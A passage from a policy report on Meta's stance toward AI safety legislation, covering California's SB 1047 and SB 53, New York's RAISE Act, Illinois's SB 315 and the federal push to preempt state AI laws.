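| Shutdown | Copies held by the developer or a large computing center, with an exception for standard licences | The model, and copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
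| Fine-tuning that ends the original developer's responsibility | More than 25% of the original training compute | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| False statement of compliance | Perjury | Perjury | No perjury penalty |

Wiener replied briefly to Meta the same day. He gave fuller answers to other critics who had raised the same points, in a July 1 letter to the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an August 11 letter to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose.

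### Standards that did not exist

Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the bill's safety tests, and that companies and governments were still working out which ones to use.

This was a strong objection to the June 5 text, which required developers to implement guidance from the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would create. Before training a model, developers also had to name the tests and results that would give reasonable assurance that it was safe. The committee's version required them only to consider outside guidance, but they still had to name specific tests in advance.

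The August amendments dealt with most of the rest. Calvin explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. A developer could now describe a testing procedure before training and record the specific tests before release, because it might not know at the start which tests it would need. "Reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, is the most common standard in existing liability law. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency.

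In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that standards were emerging. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published draft guidance in July, and developers had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. He added that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. Sherman wrote in June, before NIST published its draft, so the draft does not show that he was wrong at the time.

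By the end of August the bill no longer required anyone to meet a standard that did not exist, but developers still could not know in advance how much risk a court would call unreasonable. Two trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), made this complaint on August 30 when they urged Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it assumed there were standards for measuring a model's risks when there were none. The complaint is fair, though makers of most other products face similar uncertainty. The final text also gave courts some guidance, for example by telling them to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors.

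### Duties on open-source providers

Critics most often complained about the shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch". They argued that a developer could never publish its model's weights if it had to be able to turn off every copy.

The June 5 text probably did not go that far. It exempted models received under a standard licence rather than a negotiated one, and most people obtain Llama under a standard licence. But the wording was obscure, and the California Chamber of Commerce called the exceptions unnecessarily difficult to interpret. The committee simplified the wording by counting even an unmodified copy as a derivative and limiting the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer". The final text applied the same limit to the model itself. Wiener (2024) said in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that he had never intended anything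 else. The amendments fully met this objection, although Lofgren was still raising it in August.

The bill still required developers to guard against what other people do with a model, which was a bigger problem for Meta. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so Meta would have had to show that a model would not materially enable a catastrophe even after hostile fine-tuning, or keep the weights private.

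The committee itself doubted that a developer could do this. Under its version, the original developer was responsible for any fine-tuning up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum training compute of a covered model. The committee noted that a model's behavior can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee wrote of guaranteeing a model's safety across that whole range, "It is not clear that this is possible." The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care made the duty more realistic, since a developer would have to make a serious effort but not guarantee the result.

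In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, which suggests what that effort could look like. A company that can spend $100 million on training can afford such tests. The results would stop a release only if they showed a serious danger, and in that case it is hard to see why the law should allow the release.

The bill also had a rough test of marginal risk, similar to the comparison with a web search in Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The June 5 version had excluded any harm that the model did not make significantly easier. The committee narrowed that exclusion because of cases such as a robot that stabs people, whose maker could have argued that anyone can pick up a knife. On this point, the June amendments made the bill stricter for Meta. The August requirement that the model "materially"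 enable the harm restored some of the protection.

### Deterrence of open releases

Sherman also predicted that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage the release of models like Llama. He argued that small businesses and startups would suffer because open models are one of their main ways to compete.

Sherman was worried that startups would lose models that larger companies give them. Wiener replied, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements are true, but they do not address Sherman's concern. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* raises the same concern and says that many startups use open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own.

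Wiener made a better argument in his letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, where he pointed out that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary liability law, whatever the model's size. SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue, and according to Wiener only if a developer had skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. This was slightly overstated, since an imminent threat to public safety was also enough. Still, much of the legal risk that was supposed to deter Meta existed before the bill.

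The August amendments reduced the extra risk further by removing the perjury penalty and limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also specified that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not legally become its developer. This helped startups that build on open models, but not the company that publishes them.

Nobody can check Sherman's prediction because the bill never took effect. The prediction was also unusual because Meta itself decided whether to release the next Llama. The bill would probably have had some deterrent effect, because it added a state enforcer and a record of tests that a plaintiff could use. The effect would have been strongest for models with worrying test results, as the bill's supporters wanted. Other factors also affect release decisions. Meta kept its best models closed in 2026 even though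 SB 1047 was not in force.

### Meta's allies and opponents

OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, although they keep their best models closed and had no need to defend open weights. Y Combinator organized a letter against it from more than 130 startup founders. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom for a veto in an August 15 letter. The explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* reports that LeCun, in a July post, called the bill potentially harmful to research. The AI Alliance, which Meta had founded with IBM, also favored a veto.

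Some critics had less money at stake. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed the bill. In a joint letter on August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported its goals but feared it would harm open-source developers. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI said the August amendments were "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. His view supports Meta's claim that the main difficulty for open models remained.

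The bill's supporters included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company that the bill might have covered. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records a September 9 letter of support from at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including Meta.

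On July 23, the day Zuckerberg published his case for open models, Anthropic, a developer of closed models, sent the Assembly a list of changes that would let the company support the bill. Wiener accepted several of them, and Anthropic cautiously supported the bill. By contrast, Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told members of the Los Angeles Times editorial board in August that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the newspaper's *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Meta then declined to discuss the amendments. This suggests that by August Meta wanted to defeat the bill more than to improve it.

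### Newsom's veto and Meta's influence

The bill passed the legislature despite the opposition. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1 in May. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate approved the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, so Newsom's decision was likely to be final.

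Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill were mostly different from Meta's. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by praising California as the home of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected to the bill's thresholds because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he also objected to the bill putting strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, while ignoring whether people used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

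Newsom's complaint about smaller models points toward a broader law, which would have been worse for Meta. His complaint about high-risk settings is closer to the position of LeCun and the Chamber of Commerce, who wanted governments to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. His refusal to accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do also overlaps somewhat with Sherman's first objection. But Newsom agreed that safety rules were necessary, and he later convened a working group on frontier models whose work informed SB 53.

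Newsom came closest to Meta's argument on September 17, twelve days before the veto. According to Covington & Burling, he expressed concern about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". By then he had heard the argument from many people. Meta did not create his doubts, since he had also warned against overregulating AI at a public event in May, before Sherman wrote his letter.

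Little evidence suggests that Meta shaped the amendments either. The committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce when it rewrote the shutdown duty in June, and Meta was not on the committee's list of registered opponents. Sherman may not have sent his letter by then. Wiener linked the August amendments to Anthropic's concerns. Meta may have worked through trade groups or spoken privately with Newsom's staff, but neither its public letters nor the veto it wanted can show that. Evidence of influence would have to come from meeting records or from people in the governor's office.

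Meta probably mattered most to the campaign as an example of a company that might stop releasing free models. Startups, professors and members of Congress warned that SB 1047 would end the supply of free American models. The models they feared losing were largely Meta's, and Meta was telling lawmakers that the bill would discourage it from releasing more.

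## Meta and the state frontier AI bills after SB 1047

After Newsom's veto, legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote narrower bills on frontier models, and all three became law. No public letter from Meta against any of them has surfaced comparable to the one it sent Wiener in June 2024. Most of the open opposition came from trade associations, including several that have had Meta as a member. The evidence of Meta's own position is a few press statements and some lobbying records.

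### California's SB 53

Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 requires disclosures from large developers but lets them decide whether to release a model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a large developer must publish a summary of how it assessed catastrophic risk with each new frontier model. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also follow its own published framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty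 of up to $1 million.

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". Meta would therefore have to publish a report by the day it released an open frontier model. It would not have to show that the model stayed safe after hostile fine-tuning, which was its biggest difficulty with SB 1047. Less conveniently for Meta, the bill excludes the risk from information only if people can already find that information somewhere other than in a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). So a developer can compare its model with a search engine, as Zuckerberg did in 2024, but cannot excuse a risk by pointing to a rival's open-weight model.

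Meta's open models may not reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations at all. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its weights at a time, and the usual estimate of training compute counts only those. To reach the threshold, Meta would have needed about

10^26 / (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^14 tokens

of training text. That is 400 trillion tokens, about 25 times as many as it used for Llama 3.1. Later stages of training add computing that this estimate leaves out, so the model could still be covered. But if only Meta's closed models are above the threshold, the company has to publish a framework and reports on those models, and owes no report on its strongest open one.

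The industry resisted SB 53 more quietly than SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents complained mostly in Wiener's office, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Legislators then dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. No public evidence connects Meta to these changes.

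While SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland would not say whether the company opposed any of the bills before him, Wolffe reported in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*. She did say that states had proposed many poorly crafted bills that would stifle innovation. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

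The statement was milder than Meta's criticism in 2024, when the company said that Democratic lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology, according to the Washington Examiner. The United States Studies Centre described Meta's position as "soft support" with a warning about the patchwork. This is more accurate than KQED's reading of the statement as a sign that Meta had got behind the bill, because Meta praised the law only when its praise could no longer help to pass it.

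Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* instead describes Meta and OpenAI as among SB 53's "largest and most vocal opponents". It supports this with a letter from OpenAI and the industry's election spending, but cites no statement by Meta about the bill. Meta may well have lobbied against the bill in private, but it was hardly vocal. Meta's absence from the committee's list of supporters and opponents is little evidence that it didn't lobby, because OpenAI isn't on the list either and it certainly lobbied Newsom.

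Meta spent $219,800 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Wolffe, and nearly $5 million in Sacramento in the full year, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*. If the two figures count the same things, Meta spent more than nine-tenths of the money in the second half. But its filings also listed AB 1064, a bill to protect children from chatbots, and the totals do not show how much it spent on each bill.

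Some other developers took clearer positions than Meta. Anthropic formally supported SB 53. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU option would not have helped Meta, which had refused to sign the code a month earlier. Google, like Meta, does not appear on the committee's list.

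The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter, they asked for a clause saying that a developer's duties do not extend to models substantially modified by unaffiliated parties, specifically mentioning open-source models. This request would have helped Meta most. They also objected to the exemption for small developers, arguing that a company like DeepSeek could build a dangerous model too. Removing that exemption would have broadened the law.

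### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the act's inspiration. The RAISE Act left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement but barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

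The AI Alliance, which Meta cofounded, wrote to the legislature's leaders two days before the RAISE Act passed. In its summary of the letter, it argues that the bill would effectively block the release of open frontier models in New York and make developers liable for uses they cannot control. The argument is much the same as Sherman's against SB 1047, and it had some force because the RAISE Act could forbid a release. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, according to the National Law Review. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

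Meta has no known public position on the RAISE Act, though it spent money lobbying on it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one. This shows that Meta cared about the bill, but not what Meta asked lawmakers to do.

Hochul signed the act that month after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. Her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes duties close to California's, including published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and should affect open-weight models much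 as SB 53 does. The memo mentions incident reports on modified frontier models, but only with the words "if any".

Meta's allies got most of what they wanted in New York, and on some points more than they asked for. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC's requests, and that the group had preferred some of the original wording to California's. One source saw little difference between signing the new version and vetoing the bill, since the large developers already had the same duties in California. But New York's attorney general can now also punish violations.

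### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 copies most of the duties in the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions in the three laws nearly identical, so Illinois probably treats open weights much as the other two states do. Illinois also restored the audit requirement that California had dropped, which applies yearly from January 1, 2028. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

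OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, including its safety audit requirement. Meta, Google and xAI did not immediately respond to NBC News's request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. Meta has no known public position on the bill.

The trade associations concentrated on the audits. Writing for NetChoice, Bos (2026) asked Governor Pritzker in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* to veto the bill or at least strike the audit section. Three days later, CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) proposed that Illinois first study whether qualified auditors exist, as Virginia had decided to do. Both letters contain almost the same sentence about the lack of a "credible or standardized ecosystem" for audits,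 so the two groups probably coordinated or worked from a shared draft.

Their argument resembles Sherman's 2024 complaint about standards that did not exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and Bos says nobody has written any for frontier safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the argument weak and points out that the audits check whether a company follows its own framework. An auditor doesn't need an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is to find out whether Meta ran the tests it promised. Judging whether those tests were good enough is harder, and the industry has about 18 months from the signing to work out how.

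The associations are right that the state does not certify auditors, so a developer might choose a lenient one. Bos's warning about the burden on startups is less convincing, because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Trade associations as evidence of Meta's views

A company can fight a bill through an association without taking a public position. In 2025 Google registered to lobby on 17 California bills but stated its position on only one, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025). It paid groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence legislators on its behalf. Meta could have done the same with the frontier bills, but nobody has shown that it did. An association's members may also disagree, and NetChoice states in a footnote to its letter that its views are not necessarily those of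 its members.

Meta's silence at public hearings is weak evidence too. CalMatters' *Meta Platforms Inc. (Facebook)*, a database page that covers 2015 to 2018 and the years since 2023, lists no testimony by a Meta lobbyist in California after June 2018, even during the fight over SB 1047, which Meta opposed.

| Bill | Main duties in the final law | Meta's own position | Allied groups' position | Outcome |
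|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days | None stated before signing; "a positive step" afterwards | Chamber of Progress opposed; CCIA and TechNet opposed unless amended | In force since January 2026, without audits |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None known, though Meta lobbied on such bills | AI Alliance opposed; Tech:NYC sought a veto | Signed December 2025 and rewritten; takes effect January 2027 |
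| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | None known | NetChoice and CCIA sought a veto; Chamber of Progress opposed | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 |

### Which duties Meta accepts

Meta supported SB 53, so critics who say it opposes all AI regulation are overstating the case. But the bill required little new of Meta, which had published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, seven months before California required one. SB 53 did make that document compulsory and legally binding, which is a real change. Meta's tone may have been milder in 2025 only because the bill was milder.

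In its SB 1047 letter, Meta argued under its own name against liability and conditions on releasing models. Its open-weight releases explain much of this opposition but not all of it, since OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill.

Open weights are a much poorer explanation for opposing audits. Neither the NetChoice letter nor the CCIA letter to Pritzker mentions open models. OpenAI, which has published open-weight models, supported SB 315, while Google, whose best models are closed, stayed as quiet as Meta. If Meta did oppose the audits, it more likely objected to the cost or to having an outsider check whether it kept its promises.

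Meta has objected most consistently to states regulating frontier AI at all, and it put its effort into getting the federal government to override them. The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) lists Meta with OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that wanted Congress to block a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic would also prefer federal rules, but it told California's legislators that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" and supported SB 53 in the meantime.

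## Meta's political realignment and the push to override state AI laws

Only the federal government could override the state laws. Donald Trump, who had once threatened to put Zuckerberg in prison, returned to the presidency in January 2025. Reuters' *Meta taps Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025) described Meta as repairing its relationship with Trump. By the time he took office, the company had changed its head of policy, its board and its rules on speech.

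### From Clegg to Kaplan

On November 1, 2024, just before the presidential election, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could in effect have stopped American developers from publishing weights. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and opened Llama to American defence and national security users. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) describes Lockheed Martin using Llama to generate code and Scale AI fine-tuning it to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities.

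The other changes followed Trump's victory on November 5. Later that month Zuckerberg dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and brought him a pair of Meta's smart glasses as a gift, according to Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025). In December Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. On January 2 Semafor reported that Kaplan, the company's most prominent Republican, would replace Clegg as head of global affairs. Clegg had won Meta goodwill in several capitals, but a few months earlier he had called Elon Musk, by then one of Trump's closest advisers, a "puppet master".

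On January 6 Meta (2025) announced three new directors: the investor Charlie Songhurst, the car-industry heir John Elkann, and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. ABC News' *Meta adds three board members including UFC boss Dana White* called White a key figure in Trump's orbit. The next day Meta ended its fact-checking program and said it would rely on users to correct false posts, as Isaac and Schleifer (2025) reported in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*.

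Many observers thought Meta was adapting to a new government. Semafor argued that chief executives wanted things from the administration and feared its revenge. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* gave much the same explanation, but added that Zuckerberg was frustrated with how often Meta's automated moderation made mistakes.

Zuckerberg may instead have been returning to his earlier beliefs. He had defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019. In August 2024, before the election, he told Congress that Biden officials had been wrong to press Meta over posts about Covid-19, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. Kaplan had also long argued inside Meta that restrictions on political speech would fall mostly on conservatives.

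Both explanations are probably partly true. Zuckerberg may have wanted looser moderation for years, but that does not explain why Meta announced it 13 days before the inauguration. Meta's decision to open Llama to the military is harder to attribute to Trump, because Clegg was still in charge and nobody knew who would win the election. Meta had a more immediate reason to show that Llama served American security, since a senior member of Congress was calling for a law against publishing weights.

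Meta's requests to the federal government are better evidence of its position on AI policy than guesses about Zuckerberg's motives. The company sent a long list in March 2024, under Joe Biden, and another in March 2025, under Trump.

### What Meta asked of Biden and of Trump

In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden told the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of large models. The agency opened the inquiry to public comment on February 21, 2024 (NTIA, 2024).

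In its comments, Meta (2024) asked the government above all to "minimize restrictive limitations on open source AI". It compared such limits to the old export controls on encryption, which the government largely abandoned after they proved counterproductive. It pointed out that closed models can leak or be stolen, so secrecy alone does not make them safe, and suggested that the First Amendment might protect the publication of some software. It also argued that training compute was a poor measure of danger, because someone could fine-tune a small model to be as harmful as a large one. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047 six months later.

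The tone was otherwise conciliatory. Meta wrote that it was "not dogmatic" about openness and had held back some models, including a voice generator that people could have used for impersonation. It added that a developer might have business reasons not to publish a model. It asked the government to adequately fund the new US AI Safety Institute and speed up its work on testing standards.

Meta asked for a bipartisan federal law to "ensure consistent standards across the U.S.", but its recommendations did not explicitly call for overriding state laws. It also advised against "hard law at this time" and wanted agencies to build agreement around voluntary commitments first. The two requests are consistent only if Congress was to legislate later, and Meta did not say what the states should do in the meantime.

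NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* largely agreed with Meta. It advised against restricting the publication of weights "at this time" and recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restrictions later. According to NTIA's fact sheet of July 30, 2024, officials would choose indicators of particular risks, set thresholds for them, and consider restrictions or other measures if the evidence crossed a threshold. Meta had asked for quantitative standards of this kind, but to guide companies' decisions about release. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* notes that NTIA had limited power to set the government's agenda. Its advice was administration policy for less than six months, until Trump took office and rescinded the order behind it.

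Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy then invited comments for a new AI Action Plan, due by March 15, 2025. In its submission, quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and opposed export controls on them, which the ENFORCE Act had made a practical concern. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, which does not require the owner's permission. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta urged federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs and hold back innovation.

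Platformer found that the word "safety" did not appear in Meta's submission. Meta therefore cannot have repeated its request to fund the AI Safety Institute, at least by name, although the administration was cutting the institute back and Meta's support would have been more useful than in 2024. This omission is the clearest effect of the realignment on Meta's AI policy. Meta's main request was still the freedom to publish weights, and it still warned that foreign rivals would fill the gap if America restricted open models, though it could now name DeepSeek as the rival.

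Meta was less direct about state laws than some other companies. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that Google and IBM asked for federal preemption, and Just Security lists OpenAI among those who explicitly supported it. The trade group TechNet went furthest, asking for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted".

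The administration published its plan on July 23, 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It credits open models with "geostrategic value" and leaves the decision to publish one "fundamentally up to the developer". The section's modest measures would help startups and academics get computing power and encourage small businesses to use open models.

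| Meta's request | Submission | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no limits on publishing weights | 2024 and 2025 | NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being; the Action Plan left the choice to developers |
| Money and faster work for the AI Safety Institute | 2024 | The Trump administration cut it back, then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| More federal use of open models | 2024 and 2025 | The Action Plan noted their benefits for agencies with sensitive data |
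| An order declaring training on copyrighted data fair use | 2025 | Trump issued no such order with the plan |
| Consistent rules across the states | 2024 and 2025 | The Action Plan told agencies to consider limiting AI funds for states with burdensome rules |

Kaplan called the plan "incredibly important" on television the next day, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. He had reason to be pleased, but the table does not show that Meta caused these results. IBM, Mozilla and the French developer Mistral also argued for open models, and DeepSeek's success had given the administration its own reason to want American open models. Meta also did not get everything it wanted. In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still complaining that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones in training data, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes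 open source AI models again* (2026).

### The patchwork argument

The usual argument for preemption is that a developer generally trains one model for the whole country, so if fifty states set different definitions, tests and deadlines, it has to satisfy all of them, and in practice the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. NetChoice (2025) told the White House that a patchwork of state laws "creates impossible compliance burdens" and that startups were delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. The industry also argues that fifty regimes would slow development and give China an advantage, as Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

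This argument is particularly strong for open weights, because the developer of a closed model can try to refuse customers in one state, but nobody can keep a downloadable file out of New York. If New York had kept the RAISE Act's original ban on risky releases, one state could in effect have decided what Meta published in the other 49.

The frontier laws that states have passed are much less of a patchwork, because California, New York and Illinois largely copied one another. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer that meets New York's will usually meet California's. The yearly audits in Illinois are the main extra burden, and a company that passes one does not have to do anything different in the other two states. State laws vary more on particular uses of AI, such as chatbots for children or automated hiring, and a broad preemption law would override many of those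 laws too.

Opponents of preemption ask what would replace the state laws. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. If it blocked state laws without setting a federal standard, frontier developers would face almost no binding rules designed for their models, though general laws on negligence and consumer protection would still apply. A company could still publish a safety framework, but no state could penalize it for ignoring the framework.

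TechNet's version partly avoids this objection because its moratorium would end when national standards arrived. But companies already freed from state laws would have less reason to want those standards. Meta's 2024 comments have the same weakness, because the company wanted a federal law for consistency but was in no hurry for a binding one.

Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states require more, as it does with the minimum wage. Every state would then have some rule, but the patchwork would remain because states could still add different requirements. Companies that want one national rule need a law that forbids stricter state ones. Opponents of such a law might accept it in exchange for a strong federal standard, but Congress initially offered none.

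### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years, with some exceptions. The clause was far broader than TechNet's request two months earlier. It covered laws on many uses of AI, not only those on frontier models, and would have lasted the full ten years even if Congress adopted a national standard.

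The bill's sponsors were using a Senate procedure that lets a simple majority pass budget measures but excludes clauses with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitation, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. She then withdrew her support and proposed removing the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

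The moratorium was more popular than the vote makes it look. Many Republican senators had been willing to pass some version of it, and even Cruz had given up by the time of the vote. But no version had enough support, partly because conservatives cared about states' rights and about protecting children and artists.

The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Meta made no public case for the moratorium comparable to its letter against SB 1047. It may have preferred to let others argue for the measure in public, since it was hard to defend to parents and state officials.

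The campaign continued after the defeat. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* named Meta, OpenAI and Google among the companies pushing both the White House and Congress to block state rules. PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills* reports that lobbyists hoped to attach a ban on state rules to later legislation. Meta also began spending on state elections to secure friendlier legislatures in case Congress failed to act.

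### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November to override state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress passes it every year, so it can carry measures that could not pass alone. House leaders were considering it for preemption by November 17, according to the Center for American Progress in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The attempt failed within weeks, and the bill went ahead without preemption. Meta's part in the attempt is unclear. The attempt fits the plan that Bloomberg Government had described in August, but that does not show who requested it.

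Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order on a national framework for AI. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law, so the order relied on indirect pressure:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with commerce between states.
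- The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funding.
- Two federal regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to consider whether their own powers could override parts of the state laws.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

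The order built on the July Action Plan. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* had noted that the plan did not explicitly call for preemption but used funding to discourage state rules. The order went further by threatening lawsuits and asking for legislation.

The order did not stop states from regulating frontier AI. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. The order may have made some legislators more cautious, but its threat to sue states was much weaker than a federal law would have been.

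Meta had good access to the people behind the order. A photograph published by Common Dreams shows Zuckerberg at the White House on September 4, 2025, with Trump and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. The documented evidence shows that Meta was pressing the White House on state laws in August, four months before Trump signed the order, but not that Zuckerberg asked for it.

### The proposals of 2026

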